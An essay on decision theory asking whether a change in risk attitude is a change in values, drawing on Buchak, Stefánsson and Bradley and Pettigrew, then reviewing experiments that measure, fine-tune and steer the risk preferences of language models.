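On the orthodox view, a change in risk attitude alone is a change of values, because a utility function only summarises an agent's preferences over lotteries and there is no further fact about how much the agent values each outcome. If Omar's risk attitude changes, he ranks some lotteries differently, so he has a different utility function. Since nothing else could count as his values, his values have changed.

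Friedman and Savage are the usual source for this reading of utility. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) describe them as holding that the utility function represents only a person's risk attitude. Friedman wanted to call it a "choice-generating function", to distinguish it from the value of money when no risk is involved. The economist John Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, held that a rational agent values any lottery at its expected utility, and that the axioms behind this are inescapable for policy decisions.

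Friedman's name for the function fits badly with the argument's conclusion. If utility only generates choices, a new utility function means that Omar will choose differently. It means that his values have changed only if his values can't be anything other than that function. But Friedman chose the name because people also had another notion of utility in mind.

The argument also doesn't cover Mia, because her new preferences violate independence and so no expected utility function represents them. Buchak points out that anyone who treats utility as a construction from preferences must say that such an agent has no utility function. On this reading, Mia has lost her old utilities without acquiring new ones. Harsanyi would presumably have called her irrational.

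### The gambler and his book

In 1977 the philosopher John Watkins objected that expected utility theorists mistake a cautious temperament, like Bob's in Buchak's example, for a declining interest in extra money.

Bengt Hansson made the opposite complaint in 1988, with an example that Stefánsson and Bradley retell in *What is Risk Aversion?*. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he loves and refuses to swap it for an even chance of three copies or none. The gamble averages one and a half copies, so a decision analyst tells him that he is risk averse. The gambler disagrees, because he has trained himself to be neutral about risk. He refuses the swap because spare copies are worth almost nothing to him, so he could lose much more than he could gain. If having no copy is worth 0 to him, one copy 10 and three copies 11, the gamble is worth 5.5, and he can refuse it while being neutral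 about risk.

Suppose two collectors used to accept such swaps but now refuse the same gamble. The first accepted them because he gave the spare copies to friends, and stopped when his friends had all read the book. The second stopped because a run of bad luck had made him nervous. Only the first values spare copies less than he used to.

Defenders of expected utility were not persuaded. In *On the Rationale of the Bayesian Approach*, Harsanyi (1977) complained that Watkins wrote as if he had never read the basic literature. Stefánsson and Bradley discuss two answers that are more substantial.

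One objection is that people can't say how much they value spare copies, or how much they dislike risk, without thinking about which gambles they would take. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that the gambler can be right about his reason without knowing any exact amounts, and that two attitudes can differ even if nobody can tell them apart by introspection. This is a good reply to the claim that there is only one attitude, but it doesn't help an observer who has seen only the refusals and wants to know which attitude has changed.

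The other answer is that decision theory only represents choices mathematically, so it need not separate attitudes that lead to the same choices. Stefánsson and Bradley object that we often want to explain a choice as well as describe it. If we use the theory to advise someone, her utilities must exist before she makes the choice we recommend. And a theory of how people reason should distinguish the gambler's reason from the nervous collector's.

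Someone who only wants to represent choices could leave all of these tasks to another theory. But whether Omar's values have changed is a question about his reasons, so they should decline to answer it rather than answer yes.

Stefánsson and Bradley concede that one could regard the objections of Watkins and Hansson as "literally meaningless" unless we can measure utility without assuming anything about attitudes to risk.

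### Separating the two attitudes within expected utility

Alaoui and Penta argue that expected utility theory never linked the two attitudes. They imagine a second good, which they call a yardstick, that a person can trade for money without risk. Let f(m) be the amount of the yardstick that she finds as good as m dollars, so that having m dollars and y units of the yardstick is worth f(m) + y to her. They also assume that her preferences between gambles on money don't depend on how much of the yardstick she has.

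If she satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, her utility is g(f(m) + y) for some increasing function g. Giving her more of the yardstick adds the same amount to f(m) + y for every sum of money. Since this must not change her preferences between gambles on money, it can only multiply her utilities by a positive number and add a constant. The only increasing functions that behave this way are straight lines and exponentials of the form

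g(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α

Adding y to x multiplies e^(−αx) by the same factor, e^(−αy), for every x. A single number, α, therefore describes her attitude to risk as such. It is positive if she dislikes risk and zero if her utility function is a straight line.

Suppose she values m dollars at √m units of the yardstick. If α is zero, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth ½·10 = 5 units to her, the same as $25. If α is 0.2, the same gamble is worth only about 2.8 units, or $8. In both cases she values money the same way and maximises expected utility. Omar's change also fits this pattern. His strengths of preference for A, B and D are 0, 0.4 and 1, and raising α from zero to about 1.96 moves B's utility from 0.4 to 0.632.

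So a changed utility function need not mean a changed valuation of money. But we can't tell from choices between gambles on money alone whether the valuation or the attitude to risk has changed, because every increasing utility function for money is compatible with the yardstick and with many different values of α. We would need a real good that behaves like the yardstick, which would be hard to find. Free time might not work, for example, because someone with plenty of it may feel freer to gamble with her money.

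Alaoui and Penta suggest that people with the same valuation of money may differ in α because they have different personalities. This doesn't settle whether α is one of a person's values.

### Ends and means

Buchak would say that Mia's values haven't changed. For Buchak, decision theory is about choosing means to ends. Utilities measure how much someone wants each end, and probabilities measure how likely each act is to achieve it. Neither determines how to weigh a guaranteed modest success against a small chance of a great one. The person must also decide "how to structure the potential realization of the various aims he has". Expected utility theory requires everyone to choose the act with the highest average utility, but Buchak thinks rational people can choose differently.

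Suppose two actors want success equally and agree about their prospects, but one takes a steady job with a touring company and the other moves to Los Angeles hoping to become a star. If the first later quits and moves too, she may have changed only how she pursues what she always wanted. Likewise, Mia has the same ends as before but a more cautious strategy.

Philosophers often distinguish basic preferences, which don't rest on any others, from derived ones, which rest on other preferences together with beliefs. A derived preference normally changes only if a belief or a more basic preference does. For example, someone may prefer the 8:00 train to the 8:20 because she wants to be on time and believes that the 8:20 runs late. If she learns that the 8:20 is now punctual, she may switch trains without any change in her values.

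Mia's new preference for B over the gamble doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because her beliefs about the odds are the same and she wants A, B and D as much as before. Perhaps, as Buchak holds, preferences between acts also derive from a strategy, which is neither a belief nor a desire. Or perhaps Mia has acquired a new basic preference about risk itself.

News could make Mia more cautious by changing either her beliefs or her attitude to risk. Suppose a friend's business failed. If she learned from this that businesses fail more often than she had thought, her beliefs have changed, and her new caution about investing follows from them. If the failure only frightened her and she still gives businesses the same odds of failing, the news caused her caution without giving her a reason for it, and her attitude to risk has changed.

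Omar is a problem for Buchak's view. His risk function is p both before and after the change, so on her formula all his new caution must come from a change in his utilities. If utilities measure how much someone wants each end, this implies that Omar wants B more, which is false. Buchak accuses expected utility theorists of making the same mistake about Bob. She could reply that utility is whatever her axioms measure, but that is the same as the orthodox answer.

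### Wanting chances to be spread in a certain way

Stefánsson and Bradley agree that Mia may value the outcomes as she did before, but they think that her risk attitude is itself a desire. Buchak distinguishes beliefs from desires by saying that we try to make our beliefs fit the world and the world fit our desires. Cautious people try to make the world fit their caution by refusing bets, hedging the risks they already have and spreading their savings. By Buchak's test, caution is therefore a desire that good things be spread evenly over the ways the world may turn out. If so, Mia wants something that she didn't want before.

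Buchak could reply that arranging the world to suit an attitude doesn't show that one wants the arrangement for its own sake. Someone who always drives on motorways arranges her journeys to suit that habit, but she may care only about arriving. Stefánsson and Bradley need some sign that cautious people care about chances apart from the results, and their formal theory shows what such a sign would look like.

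They add propositions about chances, such as "the chance that I win $100 is one half", to Jeffrey's theory, so that a lottery is a combination of such propositions. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent evaluates a proposition by averaging over the ways it could be true. They assume nothing about how the utility of a half chance of winning a prize compares with the utility of the prize.

We can measure this by comparing bets on two coins. One coin is fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, and the agent is equally confident of each. A bet on heads with this mystery coin gives her either certainty of the prize or no chance of it, so its utility is halfway between the utilities of the two. A bet on heads with the fair coin gives her a half chance. Her preference between the bets shows whether a half chance is worth more or less than half as much to her as certainty. We use her uncertainty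 about the mystery coin to measure utility, as von Neumann and Morgenstern use lotteries.

Suppose Mia has the attitude that Stefánsson and Bradley describe, with A worth 0, B worth 0.4, D worth 1 and a half chance of D worth 0.25. The mystery coin is then worth 0.5 to her, so she chooses it over B, although she refuses the fair coin. Buchak's formula uses only Mia's probabilities, which are one half for both coins, so both bets are worth 0.25 under it and she refuses both. The theories therefore differ on what Mia would choose, as well as on whether to call her caution a desire.

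In experiments, most people prefer the bet with known chances. Buchak's theory doesn't explain this and isn't meant to. Stefánsson and Bradley explain it by supposing that a half chance is worth more than half as much as certainty, say 0.6. Someone with that attitude will still refuse a fair coin toss for D if B is worth more than 0.6 to her. If Stefánsson and Bradley are right, people who refuse fifty-fifty gambles usually do so because of how they value the sure outcomes, while their attitude to chances makes them more willing to gamble.

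Ordinary questions about gambles can't establish whether someone's values have changed or only her attitude to risk. In a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people on average valued a 50% chance of $100 at $36. This could mean that every dollar has the same value and a half chance is worth 36% as much as certainty, or that a half chance is worth 60% as much and the first $36 is worth 60% as much as $100. If someone's answer later falls from $36 to $30, either she values the half chance less or she values $30 more relative to $100.

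A drawback of the theory is that Mia must think at least one result is worse for having come from a gamble. The utility of the fair coin bet is the average of the utilities of its two results, where each result includes the fact that it came from an even chance. If she didn't care where a result came from, the bet would be worth ½·1 + ½·0 = 0.5, but it is worth only 0.25. Winning D might be worth 0.75 to her, for example, and getting A might be worth −0.25.

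A person satisfies what Stefánsson and Bradley call "chance neutrality" if, once she knows whether an outcome happened, she doesn't care what its chance was. They show that expected utility's averaging formula amounts to this condition. They also argue that rationality doesn't require it, because it restricts what a person may value rather than how her values must fit together.

Their argument defends people who care about past chances, but it doesn't show that most cautious people do. A driver who gets home and learns that her brakes had an even chance of failing may feel that the journey was bad. Another driver may think that all that matters is that she got home, yet refuse to drive the car again. The theory fits the first driver better, and Buchak's fits the second.

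A person may also have no single risk attitude to change. For Stefánsson and Bradley, a risk attitude depends on how someone's desire for a good compares with their desire for chances of that good. A gambler who is risk-neutral about money in the casino may therefore be extremely careful with his health. This fits Keller's finding that relative risk attitudes differ from one attribute to another. Buchak's formula, by contrast, uses the same risk function for all goods.

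### What the axioms leave open

Baccelli (2017), in *Risk attitudes in axiomatic decision theory*, finds that the axioms of decision theory are largely neutral about risk attitudes. They therefore do little to show whether these attitudes belong with values. An expected utility maximiser can avoid risk, seek it or be indifferent to it, and Baccelli knows of no rival theory that requires any of these attitudes.

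This neutrality fits the idea that a risk attitude is just another taste, but it is weak evidence for it. We would expect the same neutrality if risk attitudes were strategies that the agent could choose under the axioms.

Baccelli adds two qualifications. Someone who violates independence may be cautious about a gamble in one setting and bold about it in another. Offered only these two options, Mia prefers B to an even chance of A or D. Now suppose we first toss another coin. On tails she gets D, and on heads she gets whichever option she has chosen. Choosing B then gives her an even chance of B or D, which is worth 0.55 to her. Choosing the gamble gives her a 75% chance of D, worth 0.75² = 0.5625, so she now prefers the gamble. An observer who ignored the first toss would think that she had grown bolder, though nothing about her had changed.

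To describe such cases, Baccelli uses the conditional certainty equivalent, the sure result that could replace a lottery inside a larger one without making the larger one better or worse. Under some standard background conditions, preferences obey independence exactly when their conditional certainty equivalents never vary with the rest of the larger lottery. So a person's caution about a gamble stays the same whatever the rest of the lottery is only if she maximises expected utility. To compare anyone else's caution fairly over time, we have to keep the rest of the lottery the same.

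The other qualification is that "more cautious" can mean more reluctant to take any risk at all or more reluctant to add to a risk one already faces. Suppose one gamble pays $15 or $5 on a coin toss, and another replaces the $15 with a second toss for $25 or $5. Both average $10, but the second is more spread out. An expected utility maximiser who never prefers a gamble to getting its average for sure will never prefer the second gamble to the first. In theories with a risk function, someone can always choose the sure average and still prefer some more spread-out gambles to less spread-out ones, so she might become more cautious in the first sense but not the second.

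### Choosing for someone whose risk attitude may change

Richard Pettigrew's *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes to risk* (2023) describes a case in which it matters whether a risk attitude is a value. A doctor has to treat an unconscious patient who has a 25% chance of having one ailment and a 75% chance of having another. The table shows the patient's utilities.

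| | Ailment 1 (25%) | Ailment 2 (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Treatment 2 | 2 | 10 |

A patient who maximises expected utility would choose Treatment 2, which is worth 8, over Treatment 1, which is worth 7.75. A cautious patient with the risk function p² would choose Treatment 1, which is worth about 7.19, compared with 6.5 for Treatment 2. The doctor learns that the patient is cautious now but will become neutral about risk if she receives Treatment 1 and has Ailment 2. The doctor must decide which attitude to use when choosing the treatment.

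If the patient's utilities were going to change instead, Pettigrew would average the earlier and later ones. Suppose the 7 would fall to 1 after the treatment. If the doctor gave the两 utilities equal weight, she would use 4 for that result and leave the other utilities unchanged. This doesn't work for risk functions, because a risk function combines all the possible results of a treatment together, and the patient will end up with different risk functions depending on which result occurs.

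Pettigrew also tries an approach based on Pietro Cibinel's work, in which the doctor considers what the patient could later complain about. She has a complaint if she would have chosen the other treatment and it would have turned out better. With Treatment 1, she has a complaint of strength 10 − 7 = 3 if she has Ailment 2, because she will be risk-neutral by then and would have chosen Treatment 2. With Treatment 2, she has a complaint of strength 10 − 2 = 8 if she has Ailment 1. Minimising the worst complaint favours Treatment 1, but this rule is itself extremely cautious and ignores the probabilities. Minimising the average complaint favours Treatment 2, whose average is 2, compared with 2.25 for Treatment 1. Weighting the complaints with p² favours Treatment 1 again. The doctor can't choose between these rules without taking sides between the patient's two attitudes.

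Pettigrew considers one way to turn a risk attitude into utilities that we can average. Suppose one option gives even chances of 9 and 1, and another even chances of 4 and 5. With the risk function p², the options are worth 3 and 4.25. We can get the same values from ordinary averages if we multiply the utility of each option's worse result by 1.5 and that of its better result by 0.5. But the second option's results then have utilities of 6 and 2.5 instead of 4 and 5, so someone who chose it should hope for the result that was originally worse. Pettigrew concludes that people with such risk functions are not maximising the average of some other kind of utility.

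This conclusion is too strong, because there are other ways to make the conversion. For example, we could lower both of an option's results by the amount that risk reduces its value. The first option averages 5 and is worth 3, so its results become 7 and −1. The second averages 4.5 and is worth 4.25, so its results become 3.75 and 4.75. The averages now match what the options are worth, and better results still have higher numbers. We would also expect this if Stefánsson and Bradley are right that people dislike results that come with a lot of risk.

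The doctor can then take averages. For the cautious patient, the risk of Treatment 1 lowers the value of each result by about 0.56, to 9.44 and 6.44. If she has Ailment 2, she will later be neutral about risk and value the result at 7, so the doctor uses the average of 6.44 and 7, which is 6.72. Treatment 1 is then worth ¼·9.44 + ¾·6.72 = 7.40 and Treatment 2 is worth 6.5, so the doctor should choose Treatment 1. But this works only if the patient minds the risk even once she knows the result, and minds it equally whichever result occurs. If she cares only about her health and is cautious in how she pursues it, as Buchak would say, the doctor still has Pettigrew's problem. A conscious patient who has to choose for herself also has this problem.

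### What each standard implies

The table shows whether Mia, Noor and Omar have stayed the same by each of the standards that these writers use.

| What must stay the same | Mia | Noor | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of sure outcomes | Same | Same | Same |
| Strength of preference between sure outcomes | Same | Changed | Same |
| Utilities, with a separate risk function | Same | Changed | Changed |
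| Order of lotteries | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Desires, including those about chances | Changed | Changed | Changed |

The order of sure outcomes is too weak a standard, since even Noor's change leaves it the same. The order of lotteries is the standard of cardinal sameness. All three changes alter it, but it doesn't distinguish between them. Requiring desires about chances to stay the same gives the same verdicts here, but it can also rule out changes that leave the order of lotteries the same. For example, someone might rank all lotteries with known chances as before but start to prefer the fair coin to the mystery coin, although she is still equally confident of heads with each. Stefánsson and Bradley would say that a half chance has become more valuable to her compared with certainty.

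The dispute about Omar is largely about words. Everyone can agree on what he would choose and how much he would say he wants B. An orthodox theorist who uses "values" only for what choices between lotteries reveal will say that his values have changed, and Hansson would say that they have not. The distinction matters in practice only when someone uses Omar's and Noor's strengths of preference for another purpose. For example, a trustee who divides sure goods according to how much people want them has a reason to give Noor more of B, but no new reason to give Omar more.

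An orthodox adviser would tell Mia to give up her new preferences because they violate independence, while Buchak would help her act on them. Buchak also disagrees with Stefánsson and Bradley about which coin Mia would bet on, whether she must be equally cautious with money and health, and whether winning D in a gamble is as good for her as getting it for sure. We can test the first two by offering her choices, but we have to ask her about the third, because once she has won D, nobody can offer her a choice about how she got it.

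## Measuring changed risk attitudes in language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are in some ways easier to test for a change in preferences than people are. An experimenter can save a copy of a model before training it further, then ask both versions the same thousands of questions. With some models, the experimenter can also read the internal numbers that determine each choice.

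In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured the risk attitudes of twelve models this way, then trained one of them towards two attitudes they had chosen in advance.

### Twelve models choose between portfolios

Each question described two investment portfolios by their average return and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return may vary. The averages ranged from 2% to 18% and the standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The model had to reply "A" or "B" in a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces in one step, so it could not write out any reasoning first.

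A language model gives every possible next token a score, then picks one at random using the softmax rule, which makes higher-scoring tokens more likely. Seven of the models, including versions of Llama and Gemma, are open-weight, so anyone can download them and read the scores. For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Buchanan and Foster asked each question 20 times and used the frequency of each answer instead.

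They assumed that a portfolio's score is κ·V plus a constant shared by both options, where V is the portfolio's value:

V = (average return) − β·(average squared return)

The average squared return equals the square of the average return plus the square of the standard deviation. V is therefore the expected utility of the portfolio for an agent whose utility for a return of x percent is x − βx². If β is positive, the agent dislikes risk, and if β is zero, it cares only about the average return.

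The score is a positive affine transformation of V. The shared constant moves the zero point and drops out of any comparison between A and B, while κ sets the unit. Only β, the curvature, affects which portfolio the model prefers. To find it, we take the gap between the two scores:

score(A) − score(B) = κ·(difference in average return) − κβ·(difference in average squared return)

Fitting this equation to hundreds of questions gives two coefficients, κ and −κβ. Dividing the second by the first and changing the sign gives β. For Llama 3.1 70B, an extra percentage point of average return raised a portfolio's score by 0.162, and an extra unit of average squared return lowered it by 0.00078, so β is 0.00078/0.162, or about 0.0048. If every score doubled, both coefficients would double and β would stay the same.

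All twelve models were risk averse. Estimates of β ranged from 0.0031 (Qwen 3 8B) to 0.0114 (Ministral 3 8B), and estimates of κ ranged from 0.039 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 1.482 (Gemma 4 31B).

A difference in κ can easily look like a difference in risk attitude. Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 70B have similar values of β, 0.0045 and 0.0048. Given a choice between a portfolio that returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10% and one that returns 8% with a standard deviation of 40%, both prefer the first. But the fitted formula implies that Gemma picks it 99.7% of the time and Llama only 67%, because Gemma's κ is nine times as large. Gemma is slightly less risk averse than Llama and much less random, but an observer who counted safe choices would call it far more cautious.

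### Training a model towards a chosen risk attitude

Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the weights of an already trained model. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that the gap between its scores for A and B would match the gap implied by a chosen β. One version had a target β of 0.0001, which is nearly risk-neutral, and the other had a target of 0.0045. On questions that neither version had seen in training, the estimated β values were 0.000087 and 0.00456.

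The paper reports that both targets fall inside the 95% confidence intervals, but with its printed standard errors, 0.000003 and 0.000017, both fall outside. The estimates miss by about 13% and 1%, which is still small compared with the distance between the targets. The paper also calls the second target "more risk averse", which is true only relative to the first. The untrained model had a β of 0.0091, so training made both versions less risk averse.

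The two targets agree about sure returns. The utility x − βx² rises with x until x reaches 1/(2β), which is 5,000% for the first target and 111% for the second. Throughout the tested range of average returns, both therefore rank a higher sure return above a lower one. They disagree about the two portfolios in the earlier example:

| Portfolio | Average squared return | Value if β = 0.0001 | Value if β = 0.0045 |
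|---|---|---|---|
| 5% average, standard deviation 10% | 125 | 4.99 | 4.44 |
| 8% average, standard deviation 40% | 1,664 | 7.83 | 0.51 |

The first target favours the second portfolio, and the second target favours the first. With κ and β as estimated after training, each trained version would choose its preferred portfolio about 95% of the time. The untrained model was more risk averse than either, but its κ was so small that it would choose the safer portfolio only about 60% of the time.

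The rescaling test leads to the same conclusion. A coin toss between losing 32% and gaining 48% has an average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 40%. If we rescale utility so that the loss is 0 and the gain is 1, a sure return of 8% has a utility of 0.50 under the first target and 0.60 under the second. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure 8% and a gamble with a 55% chance of the gain and a 45% chance of the loss. An agent with the first target takes the gamble, and an agent with the second takes the sure 8%. Training has therefore produced two sets of preferences that are ordinally but not cardinally the same.

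The ordinal half of this claim comes from the formula, since no portfolio in the experiment had a standard deviation below 10%. The closest experimental evidence is that both trained versions always preferred a portfolio with a higher average and less risk to one with a lower average and more risk.

Buchanan and Foster also trained three versions with the same target for β but targets of 1, 2 and 4 for κ. The estimates of κ were 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. If training hits the target for β each time, these versions have the same preferences and differ only in how reliably they act on them. In practice, the larger values of κ also made the model much more easily swayed by an irrelevant third option.

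We can't tell from any of these choices whether a trained model values high returns differently or is just more willing to take risks, because the formula represents both with the same curve, as expected utility did for Noor and Omar.

### What moves the estimates without any training

The quadratic formula can only be an approximation. With Ministral's β of 0.0114, utility peaks at a return of 44%, so the formula assigns a higher utility to a sure 44% than to a sure 60%. Many of the portfolios could easily return more than 44%. The formula also treats any two portfolios with the same average return and standard deviation as equally good, even if one carries a small chance of ruin and the other a small chance of a fortune. The questions never listed outcomes with their probabilities, so the answers could not reveal a separate risk function like Mia's.

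The order of the options affects the models' choices too. When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one position. Across the seven open-weight models, position alone decided 14% of the choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of those in which the options had equal value on the fitted scale. It decided none of the choices in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk. Buchanan and Foster therefore asked each question twice, swapping the portfolios the second time. The swap reverses the sign of the difference in value but not of any advantage for position A, so subtracting one gap from the other and halving the result removes that advantage.

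They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others in return and risk. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, this should not change the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. No model fully met this requirement. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the effect were the same on every question, the third portfolio would have shifted the odds between the other two about fifteenfold for Gemma and by about 17% for Llama.

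The wording of the question had the most troubling effect. The table shows β for four models under three wordings of the same choices, and under a prompt with an instruction to reason before answering.

| Model | Main wording | Compact wording | Neutral synonyms | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |
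| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |

Presenting the options more compactly made Llama almost risk-neutral before any fine-tuning, close to the result of fine-tuning it towards 0.0001. Someone who changed the wording between two tests would therefore find a large change in the model's preferences even if the model itself had not changed. Reasoning lowered β in two models and raised it in the other two, and it strengthened the position effect in all four.

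### What a before-and-after comparison needs

To find out whether training has changed a model's risk attitude, we should ask the model about the same menus in the same words before and after training, and present every menu in both orders. We also need to measure the unchanged model several times, because its answers may vary between measurements, as the farmers' answers did from one year to the next.

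Repeating the same question to an open-weight model gives exactly the same scores, so the repetitions have to vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording or the choice of menus. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their carefully chosen menus with random ones, the β of Llama 3.1 8B moved only from 0.0091 to 0.0096. Changing the wording had a larger effect on this model, with estimates between 0.0002 and 0.0091 across three wordings. That range includes the estimate after training towards 0.0045. The comparison under the main wording is good evidence that training changed how the model answers that question. A stricter test would measure β in the trained versions under all the wordings and check that it moves the same way in each.

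Private models add sampling error, since the experimenter sees only a limited number of random choices. They can also change without notice. Buchanan and Foster list most of their private models under dated or numbered versions, but the Gemini identifier ends in "latest", a label a provider can move to a newer model. Experimenters should therefore test the old and new versions side by side where possible.

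Training can also change which questions a model answers. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) compared several ways of making models more cautious. Some of the trained Gemma models responded to one set of multiple-choice questions with long calculations and reached the length limit before naming an option. This left few usable answers, and the paper warns against treating them as rates. A before-and-after comparison should use only questions that both versions answered, and report how many questions this excludes.

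### Risk attitudes at different stages of training

Developers first train a model to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, were among the first to study how this further training affects risk attitudes. They found that it made models more cautious with investments, enough that the models might invest too little. Some of the added caution remained when the researchers instructed models to be risk-loving or risk-averse and asked each investment question 100 times.

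Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared six models: two that had only learned to predict text, the instruction-following versions of those two, and two with further training in mathematics or reasoning. All six scored in the "average" band of a standard 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance. But when told to be aggressive or cautious, the instruction-following versions shifted much more than the others.

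The researchers then offered each model pairs of lotteries, such as one with an even chance of $100 or $200 and another with a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. They fitted many kinds of utility function to each model's choices and tested how well the best one predicted new choices, which guessing would get right half the time.

| Model | Training | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text only | 70% |
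| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instructions | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Reasoning | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Text only | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Instructions | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | Mathematics | 74% |

If no utility function fits a model well, comparing its fitted utilities with those of a later version tells us little. Wang and colleagues rightly criticise earlier work for interpreting utility functions without checking the fit. But a fitted function may predict a model's choices poorly either because the model has no stable utility function or because it has one but chooses very randomly. The untrained Llama in Buchanan and Foster's experiment would pick the safer of the two example portfolios 60% of the time, so even its exact utility function would predict that choice correctly only 60% of the time. Reading the model's internal scores would distinguish between these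 explanations, because randomness in the choice of token doesn't affect the scores.

Wang and colleagues also tried to give models six target risk attitudes, including logarithmic utility and a strongly risk-seeking function. Fine-tuning helped, but showing a model up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not. The best method was direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. After this training, the models made the target's choice in 85% to 98% of new pairs. The target choices were partly random, so the target functions themselves predicted only 94% to nearly 100% of them.

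These figures don't show that training installed the exact target. Two of the targets were utility functions with a constant relative risk aversion of 1 and 0.71, which would rank most pairs of lotteries the same way, so a model trained on one could score well on the other. Estimating the curvature after training, as Buchanan and Foster did, is a more precise test than counting matching choices.

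On a questionnaire about several areas of life, models trained on lotteries changed their attitude to financial risk much more than their attitudes to health, ethical, social and recreational risks. This suggests that training did not adjust a single risk attitude. People's risk attitudes also differ from one kind of good to another.

### Steering a model and training it to play a part

One can alter a model's internal activity while it runs instead of retraining it. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) did this with Gemma 2 9B in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*. They had the model choose 3,000 times between two gambles with possible payoffs of $0, $50 and $100. The chosen gamble stayed for the next round and a random new one replaced the other, so the gambles the model liked best came up most often. They then looked for a pattern of internal activity that predicted how much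 the model liked a gamble, and added or subtracted that pattern while the model answered new questions.

Two of the four test choices were an 80% chance of $4,000 against $3,000 for sure, and a 5% chance of $100 against $5 for sure. The other two used the same numbers as losses. Adding the pattern made the model more likely to take the risk, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A simpler pattern, taken from the difference between words such as "danger" and words such as "safety", had little effect on these choices.

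Steering makes before-and-after comparisons easy because the experimenter can switch it on and off without changing the model's weights. But it may change more than a risk attitude. Steering also changed the model's ratings of how risky 150 real activities were, and when pushed towards risk, the model more often rated them "slightly risky" or "a minor offense". If the model now estimates the danger as lower, its beliefs have changed, and it might take more risks for that reason alone. The gambles with stated probabilities are better evidence of a changed attitude.

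The preferences that Zhu and colleagues began with were not those of an expected utility maximiser. Under expected utility, moving a 10% chance from $0 to $50 adds the same value whatever the starting gamble, so on a map of all the gambles, the lines joining equally good gambles are straight and parallel. The researchers found a different pattern, which did not match prospect theory either. So we can say that steering changed the model's choices, but we cannot use the rescaling test to say how its utility function changed.

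In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tried to make language models adopt the risk attitudes of particular people. They used another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to write descriptions of 400 imaginary people, then trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B to attribute suitable statements to each person, such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles" for a risk-seeker. They then described new people and asked the models to choose between gambles and sure sums on their behalf.

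The models' choices moved in the intended direction, even though the training used statements rather than gambles, but the change was small. For people described as cautious about both gains and losses, the function fitted to Llama's choices gave a $100 loss about 28% of the weight of a $100 gain before training and about 37% after it. A cautious person would give the loss at least as much weight as the gain. The prompt also required the model to switch exactly once from accepting sure sums to rejecting them, which may have made its answers look more consistent than they otherwise would have.

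This Llama model seems risk-seeking, while Buchanan and Foster found a slightly later version risk-averse. The two experiments used different questions, and one asked the model to answer for someone else. Estimates from different studies therefore cannot replace measurements taken before and after a change.

### Do language models maximise expected utility?

Fitting a utility function to a model's choices assumes that the model values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering*. They estimated a utility for each lottery as if it were one more outcome, then compared that estimate with the weighted average. The average difference between the two was smaller in larger models. The same was true for lotteries whose probabilities the model had to work out.

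This supports the use of expected utility for large models, but some error remains. Averaging over many lotteries can also hide a systematic departure, such as a tendency to undervalue 50% chances. The result also does not show whether larger models are cautious or bold.

Later papers, including *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), test models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes one such test that found widespread violations, though models that used more tokens for reasoning obeyed the axioms much better. These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, since a model can come close to the right averages and still violate an axiom, which allows no exceptions. They are also a reason for caution about single-token experiments, because a model may fail a test of expected utility when it answers immediately but pass if it can reason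 first.

When a model does fail, the failure may not show which axiom the model violated. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes this point about Allais's choices. Most people read them as a violation of independence, which a risk function such as Mia's could explain. The philosopher Isaac Levi read them instead as the choices of someone who lacks a complete ranking of the options but does not violate independence. If a model starts to make Allais's choices after training, it may have become cautious, as Mia did, or it may have lost a preference. Slightly improving one of the options would help to tell these apart, as it does with other gaps in an agent's preferences.
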